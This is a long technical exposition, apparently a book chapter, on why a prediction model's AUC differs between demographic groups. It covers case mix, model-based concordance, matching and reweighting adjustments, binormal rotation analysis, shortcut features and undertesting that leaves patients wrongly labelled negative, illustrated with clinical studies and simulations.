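Medical statisticians encountered this problem when testing prediction models on patients from new hospitals, which they call external validation. A lower AUC there may mean that the model's coefficients are wrong for the new patients, or only that the new patients are more alike. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) describes two benchmark AUCs that Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg proposed in 2010 to separate these explanations. The first is the AUC to expect if all the predicted risks are correct. To calculate it, the analyst simulates an outcome for each new patient from their predicted risk, computes the AUC, and averages the results of at least 100 repetitions. The second is the AUC after refitting the model's coefficients to the new patients.

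Van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues (2016), in *A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings*, replaced the imaginary outcomes with a direct calculation, the model-based concordance (mbc). In a large sample with predicted risks pᵢ and average prediction p̄, the expected AUC works out as

mbc ≈ ½ + (average of |pᵢ − pⱼ| over all pairs) / (4p̄(1 − p̄))

The mbc is the risk-spread formula with predicted risks in place of true ones, so it can be calculated without outcome data. The difference between two groups' mbc values is the AUC gap expected from case mix alone if the model's predicted risks are correct. If we treat the scores in the fourteen-case example as predicted risks, the mbc is 0.78 in group a and 0.76 in group b. Case mix would then account for 0.02 of the observed gap of 0.17. With so few people, the rest could be due to chance.

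Nieboer and colleagues simulated models with one predictor and tested them on new patients. These are the median results with 200 patients in each sample:

| New patients | AUC at development | AUC in new patients | mbc in new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same spread, same effect of the predictor | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Narrower spread, same effect | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Wider spread, weaker effect | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

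With the narrower spread, the AUC falls although the model is still correct. In the last row, the predictor's standard deviation rises by half while its coefficient falls from 3 to 2. These changes cancel, so the AUC stays the same although the predictions are now too extreme. A test based only on the change in AUC flagged a problem in 39% of runs with the correct model and in 2% of runs with the wrong coefficients. Similarly, two groups can have the same AUC even when the model is wrong for one of them.

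Real validations contain both kinds of change. Nieboer and colleagues took a model of death after brain injury, with an AUC of 0.71 in the trial used to build it, and tested it on 14 other studies. In one, the AUC was 0.68 and the mbc was 0.69, so the drop from 0.71 mostly reflects more similar patients. In another, the AUC was 0.69 but the mbc was 0.77, which suggests wrong coefficients. In a third, the AUC was 0.85 and the mbc was 0.73. The AUC can exceed the mbc because true risks can be more spread out than predicted ones.

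*A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) recommends measuring how much the patients in a new sample differ from those used to build the model before interpreting the AUC. The framework compares the standard deviation of the predicted log-odds in the two samples. It also trains a "membership model" to tell the two sets of patients apart, which is hard if they are alike. The paper's model for diagnosing blood clots in leg veins had an AUC of 0.79 in the 1,295 patients used to build it, 0.76 in a new sample with almost the same spread, and 0.82 and 0.85 in two samples with a wider spread. In the sample with the highest AUC, the predictors were also more strongly related to the disease, so the wider spread may not fully explain the increase.

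A calibrated version of the mbc first adjusts the predictions to the outcomes in the new data. In *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* (van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2019), a brain-injury model had an expected AUC of 0.85 among the European patients it was built on. For 3,135 patients elsewhere, the mbc was 0.83 and the calibrated version 0.78, so case mix accounted for less of the drop than miscalibration did. The calibrated version can also make estimates for small groups more stable by pulling them towards the average. In simulations with 40 hospitals of 200 patients each, this reduced the typical error from 0.047 to 0.028. But estimating how much groups vary takes roughly ten groups, more than most audits by race or sex have, and pulling estimates towards the average also shrinks real gaps. *Model-Based ROC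 Curve* (Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau, 2021) applies the same approach to the whole curve.

### Two opioid models in Michigan

A model can have a higher AUC in a group that makes up little of its training data, though auditors usually expect it to do worse there. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* (Ladhania, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from 24,040 surgical patients at the University of Michigan, of whom 89% were White and fewer than 5% were Black. A logistic regression predicted which patients would still be filling opioid prescriptions more than three months after surgery, as 26% of Black patients and 20% of White patients were. In test data from later operations, the AUC was 0.93 in Black patients (95% interval 0.88 to 0.97) and 0.86 in White patients (0.85 to 0.88), a difference with a p-value of 0.004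 by DeLong's test.

To check whether this was specific to one model, the team tested another published model, which predicts new opioid use among patients who had not recently filled an opioid prescription before surgery. They refitted it because the Michigan records lacked some of its variables. The AUC was 0.71 in Black patients (0.59 to 0.82) and 0.59 in White patients (0.55 to 0.62). This gap of 0.12 is larger but not statistically significant (p = 0.075). Only 62 Black patients in the entire cohort, including the training data, had the outcome.

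The team then asked whether the models would also do better on White patients who resembled the Black patients. They estimated each person's propensity score, here the probability of being Black given gender and nearly all the predictors in both models, but not the outcome. They paired each Black patient in the test data with the White patient who had the closest score, using no White patient twice, and repeated the exercise with two White patients for each Black patient. The models themselves stayed the same. The first model gave these results:

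| Test patients | AUC (95% interval) | Gap from Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.926 (0.88–0.97) | |
| White, all | 0.86 (0.85–0.88) | 0.066 |
| White, one match per Black patient | 0.88 (0.83–0.94) | about 0.05 |
| White, two matches per Black patient | 0.89 (0.86–0.93) | about 0.04 |

After matching, the gap was no longer significant. The second model showed a similar pattern. Retraining the models on matched data also shrank the gaps.

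The loss of significance is weak evidence, because matching discards most of the White patients. The intervals imply a standard error of about 0.036 for the gap with one match per patient, so even the original gap of 0.066 would not have been significant in a sample that small. The drop in the gap itself, by about a third with one match and nearly half with two, is more informative. Ladhania and colleagues conclude that patient characteristics can explain much of the gap, but more than half of it remains after matching, and the estimates are too imprecise to establish how much these characteristics explain.

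The spread of risk probably explains the gap. Black patients had more varied predicted risks and reported a wider range of pain before surgery, and matching made White patients' predicted risks more like theirs. Ladhania and colleagues suspect "upstream bias", meaning problems that enter the data before anyone trains a model, such as unequal access to care. In that case, a high AUC would not show that a group is well off. People would be better off in a group where everyone has a low risk, even though a model would rank them poorly, than in a group where some have a very high risk.

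Matching can't prove that explanation because, as the team acknowledges, unmeasured differences between patients or errors in the recorded outcomes could produce the same pattern. Their main measure of disadvantage describes neighbourhoods, not individuals, and all the data come from one academic medical centre. The method also needs enough White patients who resemble the Black patients. Matching doesn't always shrink a gap, either. In a kidney injury study the team cites, matching did not reduce the difference between the sexes.

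### Reweighting the population to resemble a group

Weighting can make the same kind of comparison without discarding anyone. Pfohl and colleagues call their version controlled evaluation. For group a, it works as follows:

1. Choose what to control for, such as the features, the label or the score.
2. Train a second classifier to predict from this variable whether a person belongs to group a.
3. Weight everyone in the population by that predicted probability.
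4. Compute the weighted AUC of the population and subtract it from the ordinary AUC of group a.
5. Resample the test data to get a confidence interval for the difference.

Weighting the population by P(A = a ∣ X) gives it the same feature distribution as group a, because P(X) × P(A = a ∣ X) is proportional to P(X ∣ A = a). These weights cannot exceed 1, whereas dividing one group's distribution by another's can produce very large weights.

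In the clinic example, suppose groups a and b are equally large, and group a has the even mix of risks while group b has the narrow one. One in six people with risks of 10% or 90% belongs to group b, so people with those risks get a weight of 0.17, and everyone else gets 0.64. The weighted population then has the same mix and the same AUC, 0.74, as group b. The adjusted difference is therefore zero, although the raw gap between the groups is 0.11. Because the population includes the group itself, the method compares a large majority group mostly with itself and can understate how different it is.

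Pfohl and colleagues tried this on simulated data, with 50,000 cases for training and 20,000 for testing. As their theory predicts, controlling for the features removed the performance differences under covariate shift or when the features almost determined the group, but generally not in the other settings. They report this pattern for AUC and other measures. However, their covariate-shift simulation is an easy test for AUC because there was hardly any gap to remove. The log-odds of risk have the same spread in both groups, and by the risk-spread formula the best possible AUCs differ by less than 0.01.

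The two census tasks mentioned earlier used Californian data on six racial and ethnic groups. Controlling for features generally did not explain the performance differences in predicting public health insurance, but it explained more of the differences in predicting income.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare two distributions only on the kinds of people common to both. If p(x) and q(x) are the feature densities in the source and target, their shared distribution is proportional to

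p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

which is small wherever either density is small. A classifier that tries to tell source from target supplies the weights. Source cases count more if they look like target cases, and target cases count more if they look like source cases. The method then splits a drop in performance into three parts. One comes from moving from the source's features to the shared ones, one from changing P(Y ∣ X) on the shared features, and one from moving to the target's features.

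Cai and colleagues tested it on shifts they built themselves, using models that predict from census data whether someone has a job. The table gives each part of the drop in percentage points of accuracy, with standard errors in brackets.

| Training data and target | More of the hard cases common to both | Changed P(Y ∣ X) | Cases rare in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia without education data, used in Maryland | 0.8 (0.7) | 6.3 (1.0) | 1.4 (0.7) |
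| Only people aged 25 or under, used on all ages | 0.2 (0.4) | 0.0 (0.4) | 17.2 (0.3) |
| Too many people aged 25 or under, used on all ages | 2.0 (0.8) | 0.3 (1.0) | 5.2 (0.6) |

Each result suggests a different repair. Adding education to the West Virginia model raised its accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. The model trained only on young people needed data on older people, and adding it raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included some older people but too few, reweighting it was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

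Cai and colleagues' theory covers averages over individuals, such as accuracy, and not AUC. The same weights can still produce a weighted AUC, and Pfohl and colleagues computed one for each group, with results much like those of their own method. If AUC_S(a) is group a's AUC after weighting it to the shared distribution, then

AUC(a) − AUC(b) = [AUC(a) − AUC_S(a)] + [AUC_S(a) − AUC_S(b)] + [AUC_S(b) − AUC(b)]

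In the clinic example, the three terms are 0.076, 0 and 0.036. The second term is zero because the model ranks patients equally well within each group when the groups' patients are alike.

All these methods depend on the classifier used to estimate the weights. In *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, de Jong, Hoogland and colleagues use propensity scores to adjust a model's discrimination to a target population's case mix. In their simulations, the results were unbiased only when the propensity model allowed for nonlinear relationships and the samples overlapped. A badly fitted propensity model could therefore leave a gap caused by case mix or remove a gap with another cause.

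### What adjustment can excuse

Critics can object that adjustment excuses a model that developers fitted poorly to one group. Suppose a lender's applicants have either full or thin credit files. Among those with full files, the model correctly assigns a 10% risk to half and a 90% risk to the other half. Rent records in the thin files would separate the same two risks just as well. But the developers trained the model mainly on full files, and it assigns a 50% risk to everyone with a thin file. If 20% of group a and 80% of group b have thin files, the AUC is 0.88 for group a and 0.64 for group b.

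Controlling for features removes this gap, because the model does equally badly on thin files in both groups. Controlling for the score also removes it, because half of the people with a score of 50% default in each group. The mbc also equals the actual AUC in each group. By all of these methods, the gap appears to be due to case mix, but a model that used the rent records properly would have an AUC of 0.90 in both groups.

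Poor measurement can be excused in a similar way. Suppose the underlying risks are 10% and 90% in both groups, but a medical test misreads a quarter of the people in group b. In that group, a high reading then means a 70% risk and a low reading means a 30% risk. A calibrated model that knows each person's group has the AUCs from the start, 0.90 and 0.70, but the narrow spread in group b comes from the test, not the patients. Controlling for the score does not expose this problem, but controlling for the reading does, because the same reading means different risks in the two groups.

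Pfohl and colleagues warn that their method can mislead in this way when a model fits poorly. They recommend using it alongside ordinary results for each group, and choosing what to control for from knowledge of how the data arose. Poor fit also needs a separate test, such as training a flexible model on the group alone and checking whether the group's AUC rises. In the lending example it would rise from 0.64 to 0.90. In the California income data, the same score from the shared model meant a different risk for people labelled "Other", who made up under 1% of the data, than for everyone else. Adding group membership as a feature did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group helped, perhaps because the category was too small to influence a shared model. These tests cannot show how much a feature missing from the data would help.

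Ignoring case mix can also lead developers to make a classifier worse. If 30% and 70% are the best risk estimates anyone can make for group b, developers told to eliminate the raw gap can do so only by ranking the members of group a less accurately.

The raw gap measures how much worse the model ranks one group as it actually is, which is what matters to the people being ranked. If a hospital uses the scores to choose whom to treat, an AUC of 0.70 leads to more mistakes than one of 0.90, whatever the cause. The adjusted gap is more useful to a developer because it shows whether the model would still rank the groups unequally if they had the same mix of features or risks. If a gap remains after adjustment, case mix is not the full explanation, and the developer should look for poor measurement or a relationship that differs between groups. The model could still fit one group badly even if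 no gap remains. At the clinic whose doctors began to keep back the clearest cases in group b, the raw gap rose from 0 to 0.11 while the adjusted gap stayed at zero. Since the scores there are the true risks, the clinic would need new features that separate the remaining patients in group b, and it should rely less on the ranking in that group until it has them.

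## Why a shared scoring rule fails one group more as the groups diverge

At the clinic in the previous section, the scores were the true risks, and the gap came from the mix of patients. A gap can also open because the scores are wrong for one group. This happens when developers fit a rule mostly to group a and then use it to rank group b, where the features relate to the outcome differently. The further the two relationships diverge, the more often the rule ranks a negative from group b above a positive from the same group. If scores are normally distributed, we can calculate how fast the gap grows.

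### The binormal model

Suppose the scores of a group's positives follow a normal distribution with mean μ1 and variance σ1², and those of its negatives a normal distribution with mean μ0 and variance σ0². Statisticians call this the binormal model. Draw a random positive and a random negative, and subtract the negative's score from the positive's. The difference is also normal, with mean μ1 − μ0 and variance σ1² + σ0², and the pair is in the right order if the difference is above zero. Therefore

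AUC = Φ((μ1 − μ0) / √(σ1² + σ0²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With means 2 apart and both variances equal to 1, the AUC is 0.92. Halving the distance between the means lowers it to 0.76, and so does doubling both standard deviations. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) uses the formula in reverse to simulate scores with a chosen AUC. For an AUC of 0.80 and unit variances, the means have to be 1.19 apart.

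A wider spread of true risk raises the AUC of a calibrated model, so one might expect a higher AUC in whichever group has more varied scores. Fong, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness for AUC via Feature Augmentation*, prove that this doesn't follow. In a group with prevalence π, the total variance of the scores is

π(1 − π)(μ1 − μ0)² + πσ1² + (1 − π)σ0²

The first term grows with the distance between the classes, which raises the AUC, while the other two come from the spread within each class, which lowers it. The total also weights the two class variances by prevalence, whereas the AUC formula weights them equally. In this example, 20% of each group is positive and the class means are 2 apart:

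| Variance of negatives | Variance of positives | Total variance | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.64 | 0.921 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.89 | 0.935 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.14 | 0.876 |

The total variance rises from row to row, but the AUC goes up and then down.

For most real classifiers the binormal model is only an approximation. *Model-free posterior inference on the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2019) points out that a score built from several features need not fit the model even if each feature does. In its example, two features have the same mean in both classes but a much larger variance in one class. A useful score has to measure how far a case lies from the mean, and that distance isn't normally distributed. The example below avoids this problem because its score is one of the features.

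### Rotating one group away from the rule

Suppose every patient takes two tests. Within each group, the two results are independent and normally distributed with variance 1 among the sick and among the healthy. In group a, sick people average 1 on the first test and healthy people −1, while both average 0 on the second, so only the first test is informative. In group b, the two averages are also 2 apart, but the line between them is rotated by an angle φ, so sick people average cos φ on the first test and sin φ on the second, and healthy people average −cos φ and −sin φ. Half of each group is sick.

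The developers fit their model to group a, so it ranks everyone by the first test alone. In group b, the averages on that test are only 2 cos φ apart, which gives

AUC(b) = Φ(2 cos φ / √2) = Φ(√2 cos φ)

while AUC(a) stays at 0.921.

| Angle | Distance between b's class means on the score | AUC(b) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.00 | 0.921 | 0 |
| 15° | 1.93 | 0.914 | 0.01 |
| 30° | 1.73 | 0.890 | 0.03 |
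| 45° | 1.41 | 0.841 | 0.08 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.760 | 0.16 |
| 75° | 0.52 | 0.643 | 0.28 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.500 | 0.42 |

At every angle, the right combination of the two tests would rank group b's patients with an AUC of 0.921, so group b is no harder to diagnose than group a. At 60 degrees, the log-odds of disease in group b are 1.00 times the first result plus 1.73 times the second, so the second test, which the model does not use, is the more informative one. The disease looks different in the two groups (presentation shift), and the same pair of results also implies a different risk in each. The total variation bound derived earlier allows a gap of up to 0.39 at this angle, more than twice the actual gap of 0.16.

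Beyond 90 degrees, a high result on the first test indicates health in group b, and the model ranks the group's members worse than chance. At 120 degrees, AUC(b) is 0.24. Fong and colleagues describe how this can happen in practice when a large group and a small one share a single set of weights. If features relate to the outcome in opposite ways in the two groups, the large group determines the weights.

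### Why doubling the angle more than doubles the gap

The gap is Φ(√2) − Φ(√2 cos φ). Differentiating it with respect to φ, in radians, gives the slope:

slope = sin φ × exp(−cos² φ) / √π

The AUC gap grows at a rate of zero at 0 degrees of rotation, about 0.02 per 10 degrees at 30 degrees, 0.07 at 60 degrees and 0.10 at 90 degrees.

Both factors in the slope start small. The sine starts small because a slight rotation hardly changes the distance between the classes along the first test, and 97% of that distance remains at 15 degrees. The exponential reflects how many pairs are nearly tied, since a small change in scores can reverse a pair only if the positive was barely ahead of the negative. Such pairs are scarce while the classes are far apart. They become common as the classes overlap more, so each further degree reverses more pairs.

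For small angles the gap is roughly 0.10 × φ², so doubling the angle makes it about four times as large. The gap grows faster at larger angles, and at 60 degrees it is five times the gap at 30. The early stages of such a shift are therefore hard to detect. The audit described earlier, with 40 positives in the smaller group, could reliably detect only gaps of 0.12 or more, which here would require a rotation of more than 50 degrees.

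Other kinds of divergence give curves of a different shape. If group b's class means move closer together without rotating, the gap grows from the start. It is 0.02 when the distance between the means has shrunk by a tenth, 0.16 when it has halved, and 0.42 when the means coincide. If the test instead becomes noisier in group b, the gap levels off. Standard deviations of 2, 4 and 8 give gaps of 0.16, 0.28 and 0.35, and the gap can't exceed 0.42 however noisy the test becomes, because a useless test still has an AUC of 0.5. We therefore can't predict the gap from the strength of a shift unless we also know what kind of shift it is.

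### What the gap needs in order to grow

The gap in the table grows because both groups share one scoring rule, the developers fitted that rule to group a, and group b needs a different one. Changing any of these three conditions changes the outcome.

If each group has its own rule, both AUCs are 0.921 at every angle. Adding a term for group membership to a logistic regression doesn't achieve this, because it only adds a constant to the log-odds of everyone in group b. The weights on the two tests also have to differ between groups. In simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, giving the model each person's group generally improved its predicted probabilities when people with the same features had different risks in different groups, but the AUC sometimes stayed the same.

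Using separate scoring rules can reduce accuracy for a small group. *Bias-inducing geometries* (Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues, 2022) analysed a mathematical model in which each of two groups has its own linear labelling rule, while one linear classifier learns from both. The paper measured accuracy, not AUC. If the two labelling rules were similar enough and the dataset was not too small, a group that made up 10% of the data got more accurate predictions from the shared classifier than from one trained on that group alone, because the larger group's data also contained information about the smaller group.

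If the developers fit one rule to equal numbers from both groups, its direction lies halfway between the two by symmetry, at an angle of φ/2 to each. Both AUCs are 0.890 when the groups are 60 degrees apart and 0.841 when they are 90 degrees apart. This closes the gap, but group a is ranked less accurately than before. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also found that equal numbers gave equal accuracy when the groups were otherwise alike, but not when the features varied more within one group than within the other. A group with only 10% of the data could even get the more accurate predictions if its members were similar enough to each other.

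If the groups need the same rule, the angle is zero and it matters much less whose data the developers use. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) notes that when one group's training data are biased, the other group's data are sufficient if the same classifier is best for both. Under pure covariate shift, the same rule is best for everyone, though a gap from case mix can remain. A pure prevalence shift changes the risk that goes with each score but not the direction of the best rule.

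A shared scoring rule can fail one group more even when the true relationship is the same in both, in two cases. The first is when the model is too simple for that relationship. Suppose a disease is common among small children and the very old and rare in between, and that most of group a is over 40 while most of group b is under 40. Risk depends on age in the same way in both groups, but a straight-line rule fitted to group a gives higher scores to older people, so it ranks most of group b backwards. The second is when data is scarce. In the model of Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, the classifier could be less accurate for the smaller group even when both groups had identical rules. This happened when group membership was correlated with the label, and it was worse with few training cases.

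The gap can also shrink and then reverse if the group that moves away from the rule was initially easier to rank. Suppose group b's class means are 3 apart instead of 2. With no rotation, AUC(b) is 0.983 and the gap is −0.06. As group b rotates, AUC(b) falls steadily, which narrows the gap to zero at 48 degrees and then widens it to 0.07 in favour of group a at 60 degrees.

When both groups rotate away from the scoring rule by the same angle, the effect on the AUC gap depends on how far apart the class means are in each group. If the means are 2 apart in both groups, a 60-degree rotation lowers both AUCs to 0.760 and the gap stays at zero. If the means are 2 apart in group a and 1 apart in group b, the gap falls from 0.16 to 0.12 at 60 degrees and to zero at 90, where the model does no better than chance in either group. If they are 4 apart in group a and 2 apart in group b, the gap first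 widens from 0.08 to 0.16 at 60 degrees, then falls to zero at 90.

### Underrepresentation and shortcuts

Underrepresentation affects the AUC gap by changing the direction of the shared rule. As group a's share of the training data rises from half to nearly all, the fitted direction moves from halfway between the two groups' best directions to group a's best direction. With the groups' best directions 60 degrees apart, the gap rises from 0 to 0.16.

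Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, prove a related result about the training loss, which penalizes wrong predictions. If a model minimizes its average loss over two groups, the minority's loss minus the majority's never decreases as the majority's share rises. They state this for a shortcut feature that always matches the label in the majority and always contradicts it in the minority. Their proof uses only the fact that each model is the best one for its own mixture, so it applies to any two groups. The difference can stay constant, as it would if the same rule were best for both groups, and the result doesn't show that the AUC gap behaves the same way.

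In the rotation example, suppose one feature separates the sick from the healthy equally well in both groups. A second feature, the shortcut, is associated with disease in group a and with health in group b. It is perhaps a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. The best scoring rules for the two groups are 53 degrees apart if the shortcut is half as strong as the first feature, and 90 degrees apart if it is equally strong. At 90 degrees, a model fitted to group a ranks patients in group b no better than chance.

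Kim and colleagues also simulated a shortcut with TabPFN, a pretrained model that classifies a new case by comparing it with labelled examples. Each case had a binary attribute, a label, and one feature reflecting each. The attribute and label were unrelated in the test data. When they agreed in 90% of the training data, TabPFN's accuracy averaged about 66% over the four combinations of attribute and label, but was only about 31% in the worst one. The median share of weight that TabPFN gave to examples with the same combination as the test case was 97% for common combinations and 23% for rare ones, so predictions for rare cases relied mostly on examples from other combinations.

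This is strong evidence that a shortcut can harm rare cases, but not that it creates an AUC gap. If we treat the two values of the attribute as demographic groups, the design is symmetrical and the AUC should be the same in both. The shortcut raises everyone's score in one group and lowers everyone's in the other, which produces many errors at a shared cut-off. It also adds equal noise to the ranking within each group. A shortcut creates an AUC gap only if it helps the ranking more in one group than in the other, as the scanner mark does.

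### Weak features

A small group can also lose out before anyone trains a model, when developers choose the features. Fong and colleagues simulated 20,000 people, 70% of them in group a and the rest in group b, with 50 features, half of them informative. The groups differed fundamentally only in size. The researchers added one feature at a time, always choosing the one that most improved AUC weighted by group size. Group b's AUC stayed below group a's throughout, even though each group had its own classifier. When they used the same strategy to predict readmission from the records of 45,715 hospital patients with diabetes, 77% of them white, AUC was much higher for white patients than for others.

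In the binormal model, a group with weak features has positives and negatives that lie close together under any scoring rule. Suppose group b needs the same rule as group a, but its class means are only 1 apart, as in the presentation-shift simulation by Pfohl and colleagues. The AUC gap is then 0.16, the same as with a 60-degree rotation. A new rule for group b would close the gap caused by the rotation, whereas only new features would help if the features are weak.

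The two causes can also be impossible to tell apart. If nobody had recorded the second test, group b would look the same in both cases, with scores on the first test 1 apart. An auditor would conclude that the disease is harder to predict in group b, when in fact the developers had left out the test that works best there.

### How much of the gap comes from sharing a rule

To separate these causes, compare each group's AUC under the shared rule with the best AUC that a rule of its own could achieve on the same features. In the binormal model, Fong and colleagues give this as

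AUC*(g) = Φ(√[(μ1 − μ0)ᵀ (Σ0 + Σ1)⁻¹ (μ1 − μ0)])

for rules that rank people by a weighted sum of features. Here μ1 and μ0 are the lists of feature averages for positives and negatives in group g, and Σ1 and Σ0 are the covariance matrices, which record how the features vary and move together within each class. The formula measures the distance between the classes relative to the noise, in the direction that separates them best. The gap then splits into

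AUC(a) − AUC(b) = [AUC*(a) − AUC*(b)] + [AUC*(b) − AUC(b)] − [AUC*(a) − AUC(a)]

The first bracket is the gap that would remain if each group had its own best rule. The other two are what each group loses by sharing one rule.

Suppose that group b's class means are 1.5 apart and rotated by 45 degrees, and that the model again suits group a perfectly. AUC(b) is 0.773, so the gap is 0.148. The best rule for group b would have an AUC of 0.856, so 0.066 of the gap would remain with separate rules. The other 0.082 comes from the misaligned rule. If two groups were equally separable and the model used a rule halfway between their best rules, both would lose the same amount of AUC and the gap would be zero, so each group's loss is worth reporting as well as the gap.

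Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, make a similar comparison for squared prediction error. They divide the difference in error between two groups under a shared model by the difference under separate models. A ratio above 1 means that sharing enlarges the gap. They derived the ratio mathematically for linear models that approximate simple neural networks, and checked it in simulations. It could exceed 1 even with equal-sized groups and no shortcuts. In one set of experiments, it was generally above 1 if the model had more parameters than training cases and below 1 if it had fewer. Strong penalties on large weights, or stopping training early, brought it close to 1. Unlike the signed AUC differences above, the ratio uses absolute differences, so it can't show whether the same group does worse under both approaches.

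Sharing a model can also narrow a gap. Subramonian and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits red or green at random and trained neural networks to tell low digits from high ones. They mislabelled 5% of the red training images and 25% of the green ones. Training a separate network for each colour produced a large gap in error between the colours, while training one shared network kept the gap small. Both colours needed the same rule, and the shared network could learn it from the more accurate red labels.

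With real data, AUC*(b) is unknown, but it can be estimated by training a model on group b alone, as in the previous section's test for poor fit. If the group is small, that model may fall well short of the best possible rule, so the true loss from sharing may be larger than the measured one. If the separate model does no better than the shared one, the shared rule may suit group b, or there may be too few cases to learn a better one. Training the separate model on increasing numbers of group b cases can help distinguish these explanations. An AUC that is still rising when all the cases have been used suggests that there are too few.

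## Gaps caused by missing or wrong labels

Most of the gaps described so far would appear even if every label were correct, but labels are often wrong, commonly because nobody tested the patient. Hospital records show a confirmed disease only for patients whom doctors chose to test, and developers commonly label everyone else negative. If doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk, more of that group's sick members are labeled healthy. Such errors in training data change the model and can create a real AUC gap, while errors in evaluation data change only the measured gap.

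Chang and colleagues call a difference in testing rates "disparate censorship", and they found it in MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of hospital records. Doctors ordered blood cultures, which help to define sepsis, in 15.2% of White patients' admissions and 13.0% of Black patients'. Black patients also had significantly lower testing rates for six of the eight other tests. These figures don't prove undertesting, because the patients may have differed in need. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues made a better comparison in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (2024) by matching emergency patients on age, sex, complaint and triage score.

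### Errors that keep the order of risk

Suppose that tests are accurate, and that doctors choose whom to test using only features that the model also has. Then

P(recorded positive ∣ X) = P(Y = 1 ∣ X) × P(tested ∣ X)

The recorded rate is the true risk times the chance of being tested, so it rises with true risk if people at higher risk are at least as likely to be tested. Suppose half the people in a group have a 20% risk and half have a 60% risk. If doctors test 50% of the lower-risk half and 90% of the higher-risk half, the recorded rates are 10% and 54%. Both are too low, but a model trained on them still ranks people correctly. If doctors instead test 90% of the lower-risk half and 25% of the higher-risk half, the recorded rates are 18% and 15%, and the model ranks the two halves in the wrong order.

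Missed diagnoses do little harm to the AUC if they are concentrated among the mildest cases. They still worsen calibration and leave fewer positive examples for training.

### Three simulated results

Chang and colleagues simulated patients with ten features, each between 0 and 1. A patient's risk score is the sum of the features, each rounded up to the next multiple of 0.2, and everyone who scores above 5 is sick. The features completely separate sick from healthy patients, so an AUC of 1 is possible. Doctors test everyone whose score reaches a threshold, plus a random 5% of the rest. They miss no sick patients when the threshold is 5, but when it is 7 they miss most of the sick patients who score below 7. The team trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the recorded labels of 2,000 patients and evaluated it on the true labels of 20,000 others. They ran each setting 100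 times.

When the two groups had identical distributions, undertesting one group produced almost no AUC gap. With thresholds of 5 for group a and 6.6 for group b, both AUCs were 0.958, and the absolute gap was 0.001 (95% interval 0.000 to 0.004). The missing diagnoses lower the recorded risk of everyone with the same features in either group, so they harm both groups equally.

A gap appeared when group b had higher risk and doctors undertested it. The feature averaged 0.55 in group b and 0.35 in group a, and doctors tested every sick person in group a.

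| Threshold for group b | Label error rate in b | AUC(a) | AUC(b) | Absolute gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0% | 0.983 | 0.990 | 0.007 (0.005–0.009) |
| 5.4 | 8.6% | 0.982 | 0.989 | 0.007 (0.005–0.009) |
| 5.8 | 14.5% | 0.980 | 0.988 | 0.008 (0.006–0.010) |
| 6.2 | 37.7% | 0.964 | 0.977 | 0.014 (0.010–0.018) |
| 6.6 | 46.2% | 0.951 | 0.968 | 0.018 (0.013–0.023) |
| 7.0 | 68.3% | 0.850 | 0.900 | 0.050 (0.040–0.062) |

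The errors now change the order of risk. Suppose that everyone who scores 5.5 or 6.5 is sick, and that group a makes up 80% of the people at 5.5 and group b makes up 80% of those at 6.5. With a threshold of 7 for group b, 81% of the people at 5.5 get a positive label but only 24% of those at 6.5, so the sicker people look healthier. If doctors undertest group a instead, the two percentages swap and the order stays correct. Chang and colleagues prove that in this case the gap shrinks to zero with enough data if risk scores are normally distributed with equal variances. In the simulation, the gap rose only from 0.007 to 0.010 (0.008 to 0.012), even when doctors missed nearly every sick person in group a.

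The fully tested group has the lower AUC in every row of the table, and its AUC also falls more. Its positives probably lie closer to the cut-off between sick and healthy, where a distorted rule reduces AUC the most. An auditor who expects undertesting to lower the undertested group's AUC would misidentify the cause of this gap.

In the third experiment, the groups had the same features, but the disease followed a different rule in group b. Chang and colleagues rotated the boundary between sick and healthy for group b, while doctors still used the original boundary to choose whom to test. Something similar could happen if doctors look for the heart attack symptoms typical of men when they examine women. The gaps below, with 95% intervals, come from rotating four of the ten features.

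| Rotation | Threshold 5.0 | Threshold 5.8 | Threshold 6.6 | Threshold 7.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.002 (0.000–0.006) | 0.004 (0.000–0.010) | 0.040 (0.029–0.057) | 0.143 (0.108–0.205) |
| 30° | 0.007 (0.001–0.013) | 0.029 (0.019–0.038) | 0.059 (0.045–0.080) | 0.147 (0.112–0.207) |
| 60° | 0.032 (0.023–0.042) | 0.082 (0.067–0.100) | 0.118 (0.099–0.142) | 0.182 (0.141–0.224) |
| 90° | 0.062 (0.050–0.078) | 0.125 (0.106–0.146) | 0.176 (0.145–0.199) | 0.215 (0.181–0.258) |
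| 120° | 0.098 (0.081–0.116) | 0.169 (0.147–0.193) | 0.227 (0.186–0.255) | 0.248 (0.204–0.289) |
| 150° | 0.123 (0.104–0.147) | 0.198 (0.171–0.220) | 0.251 (0.212–0.280) | 0.262 (0.217–0.317) |
| 180° | 0.134 (0.119–0.154) | 0.206 (0.180–0.226) | 0.253 (0.217–0.286) | 0.266 (0.224–0.319) |

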